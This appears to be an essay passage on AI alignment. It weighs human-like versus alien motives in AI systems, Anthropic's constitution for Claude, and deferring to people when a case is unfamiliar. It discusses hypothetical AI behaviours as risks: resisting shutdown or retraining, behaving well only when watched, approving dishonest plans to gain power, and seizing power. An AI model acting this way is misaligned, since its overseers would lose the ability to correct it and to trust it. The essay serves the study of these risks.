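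He replies that the argument assumes a system's motives have to be exactly right. That may be true of a system that does everything it can to bring about the future it prefers, since a small error in its goal could then be disastrous. He thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that such systems can tolerate some error. Suppose one system cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which led to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some unusual cases. The second system is dangerous only if schmonesty allows dishonesty in a case where it would help the system gain power, and the system then acts on it. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet many are reliable enough to use, even on photographs unlike those they learned from.

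The comparison with classifiers is weaker for a system that searches for plans. Suppose schmonesty lets through one dishonest plan in a thousand. A system that judges plans one at a time will approve a dishonest plan only occasionally. But if the system is trying to make money and considers 10,000 dishonest plans, about ten will get through, and the system will choose one of them if that plan would make more money than every honest plan. Carlsmith recognises this problem and points out that human-like motives don't remove it, because a system that was perfectly honest in the human sense might still find a way to take over without lying. He hopes developers can rule out enough dangerous options, partly by limiting what a system can do. He also thinks a constraint that only filters out bad actions is less fragile than a goal that a system tries to maximise.

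Carlsmith concedes that the more alien a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict what it will do in a new case. If we knew that a classifier recognised cats exactly as people do, we could be more confident about how it would label the next photograph. But he thinks similarity to people is only one source of confidence, and that extensive testing could be another. Testing is less useful if a system behaves well only because it knows people are watching, and he accepts that alien motives make this harder to rule out. He calls it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in machines smarter than people, and wants researchers to use earlier systems to find a better option.

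Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains why the company decided against training an AI system to have no values of its own and simply conform to outside instructions. One reason is that such a system would be less like a human. People have experience of human-like minds and very little of alien ones, so the company worries about going further from the familiar than it has to. It also worries that narrow rules will generalise badly. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This reasoning closely resembles the usual explanation of emergent misalignment.

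The constitution states what Anthropic hopes to achieve, and doesn't show that staying close to human minds works. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to be like a person in every respect. It asks Claude not to assume that its situation mirrors a human's when thinking about subjects such as memory and continuity, and to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight.

### Human-like minds with too much power

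Anthropic has good reason to make these exceptions. Most people would resist being killed or brainwashed, and we think they are right to. A machine that extended this attitude to itself would be generalising as a person does, and it would resist being shut down or retrained.

People also have a poor record with great power. Many rulers whom nobody could remove, including some who began as sincere reformers, have imprisoned or killed their critics. Most people's good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act if nobody could punish them. A powerful AI system with a typical human character might be impossible to punish. It might also run as a million copies that all made the same mistake, whereas a million people would disagree with each other.

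A machine can be "human-like" in Carlsmith's sense and still pose this danger. He means that its motives are built from human concepts, so a machine that wanted to turn the world into paperclips would count as human-like if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do. People could predict such a machine's behaviour fairly well, but this would protect them only if they also had the power to stop it.

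### Deferring when a case is unfamiliar

An AI system that could tell when a case was unfamiliar, and ask about it, might not need to generalise as a person would. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on worktops with nothing else on them, and now finds a vase in the way. Its training doesn't determine whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or indifferent. The robot doesn't have to work out which, as long as it stops and asks someone.

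Asking usually costs much less than a serious mistake. If an interruption costs $5 and a mistake would cost $50,000, the robot should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 10,000. But the costs add up. If 1,000 systems each make 100 decisions an hour and ask about 1% of them, people will have to answer 1,000 questions an hour, which is full-time work for 17 people at one question a minute.

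The harder problem is recognising which cases are unfamiliar. Every case differs from past ones in some way, and the system has to detect the differences that matter to people. A classifier that has learned to look for snow may treat a husky on grass as an ordinary case and confidently give the wrong answer. Researchers found a similar problem when they let programs ask for help in the video game where the coin had always been at the right-hand end. When the coin moved, sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar input did badly because the new levels looked much like the old ones. A simple rule of asking for help after a long time on a level without finishing it worked better. Deferring therefore still requires some human-like generalisation, but the system only has to judge roughly what might matter, and it can err towards asking too often.

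Simple instructions can also make AI systems safer. Researchers told language-model agents that they could quit a task, and should quit if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Ratings of the agents' safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while their helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

These methods assume the system is willing to defer. *I'm sure Eliezer has written about this previously*, a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's views, contains the objection that deference is "an unusually anti-natural shape for cognition". On this view, almost any detailed way of thinking leads a capable mind away from deferring, so training on human-labelled examples is unlikely to produce a mind that reliably defers. A person might defer to her doctor about medicine, but she probably wouldn't let the doctor rewrite her values. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but isn't convinced it is decisive.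 He thinks a system could treat deferring as a rule about how to act now, much as an honest person refuses to tell a lie even if it would save her from telling several later.

Even a system that defers perfectly is only as safe as the people it defers to. If it asks a ruler whether to help him arrest his opponents, he will probably say yes. In its constitution, Anthropic deals with this case separately by asking Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. To follow that instruction, Claude has to recognise illegitimate seizures of power in forms that nobody has described to it, and it can't leave the judgement to whoever is giving the orders.
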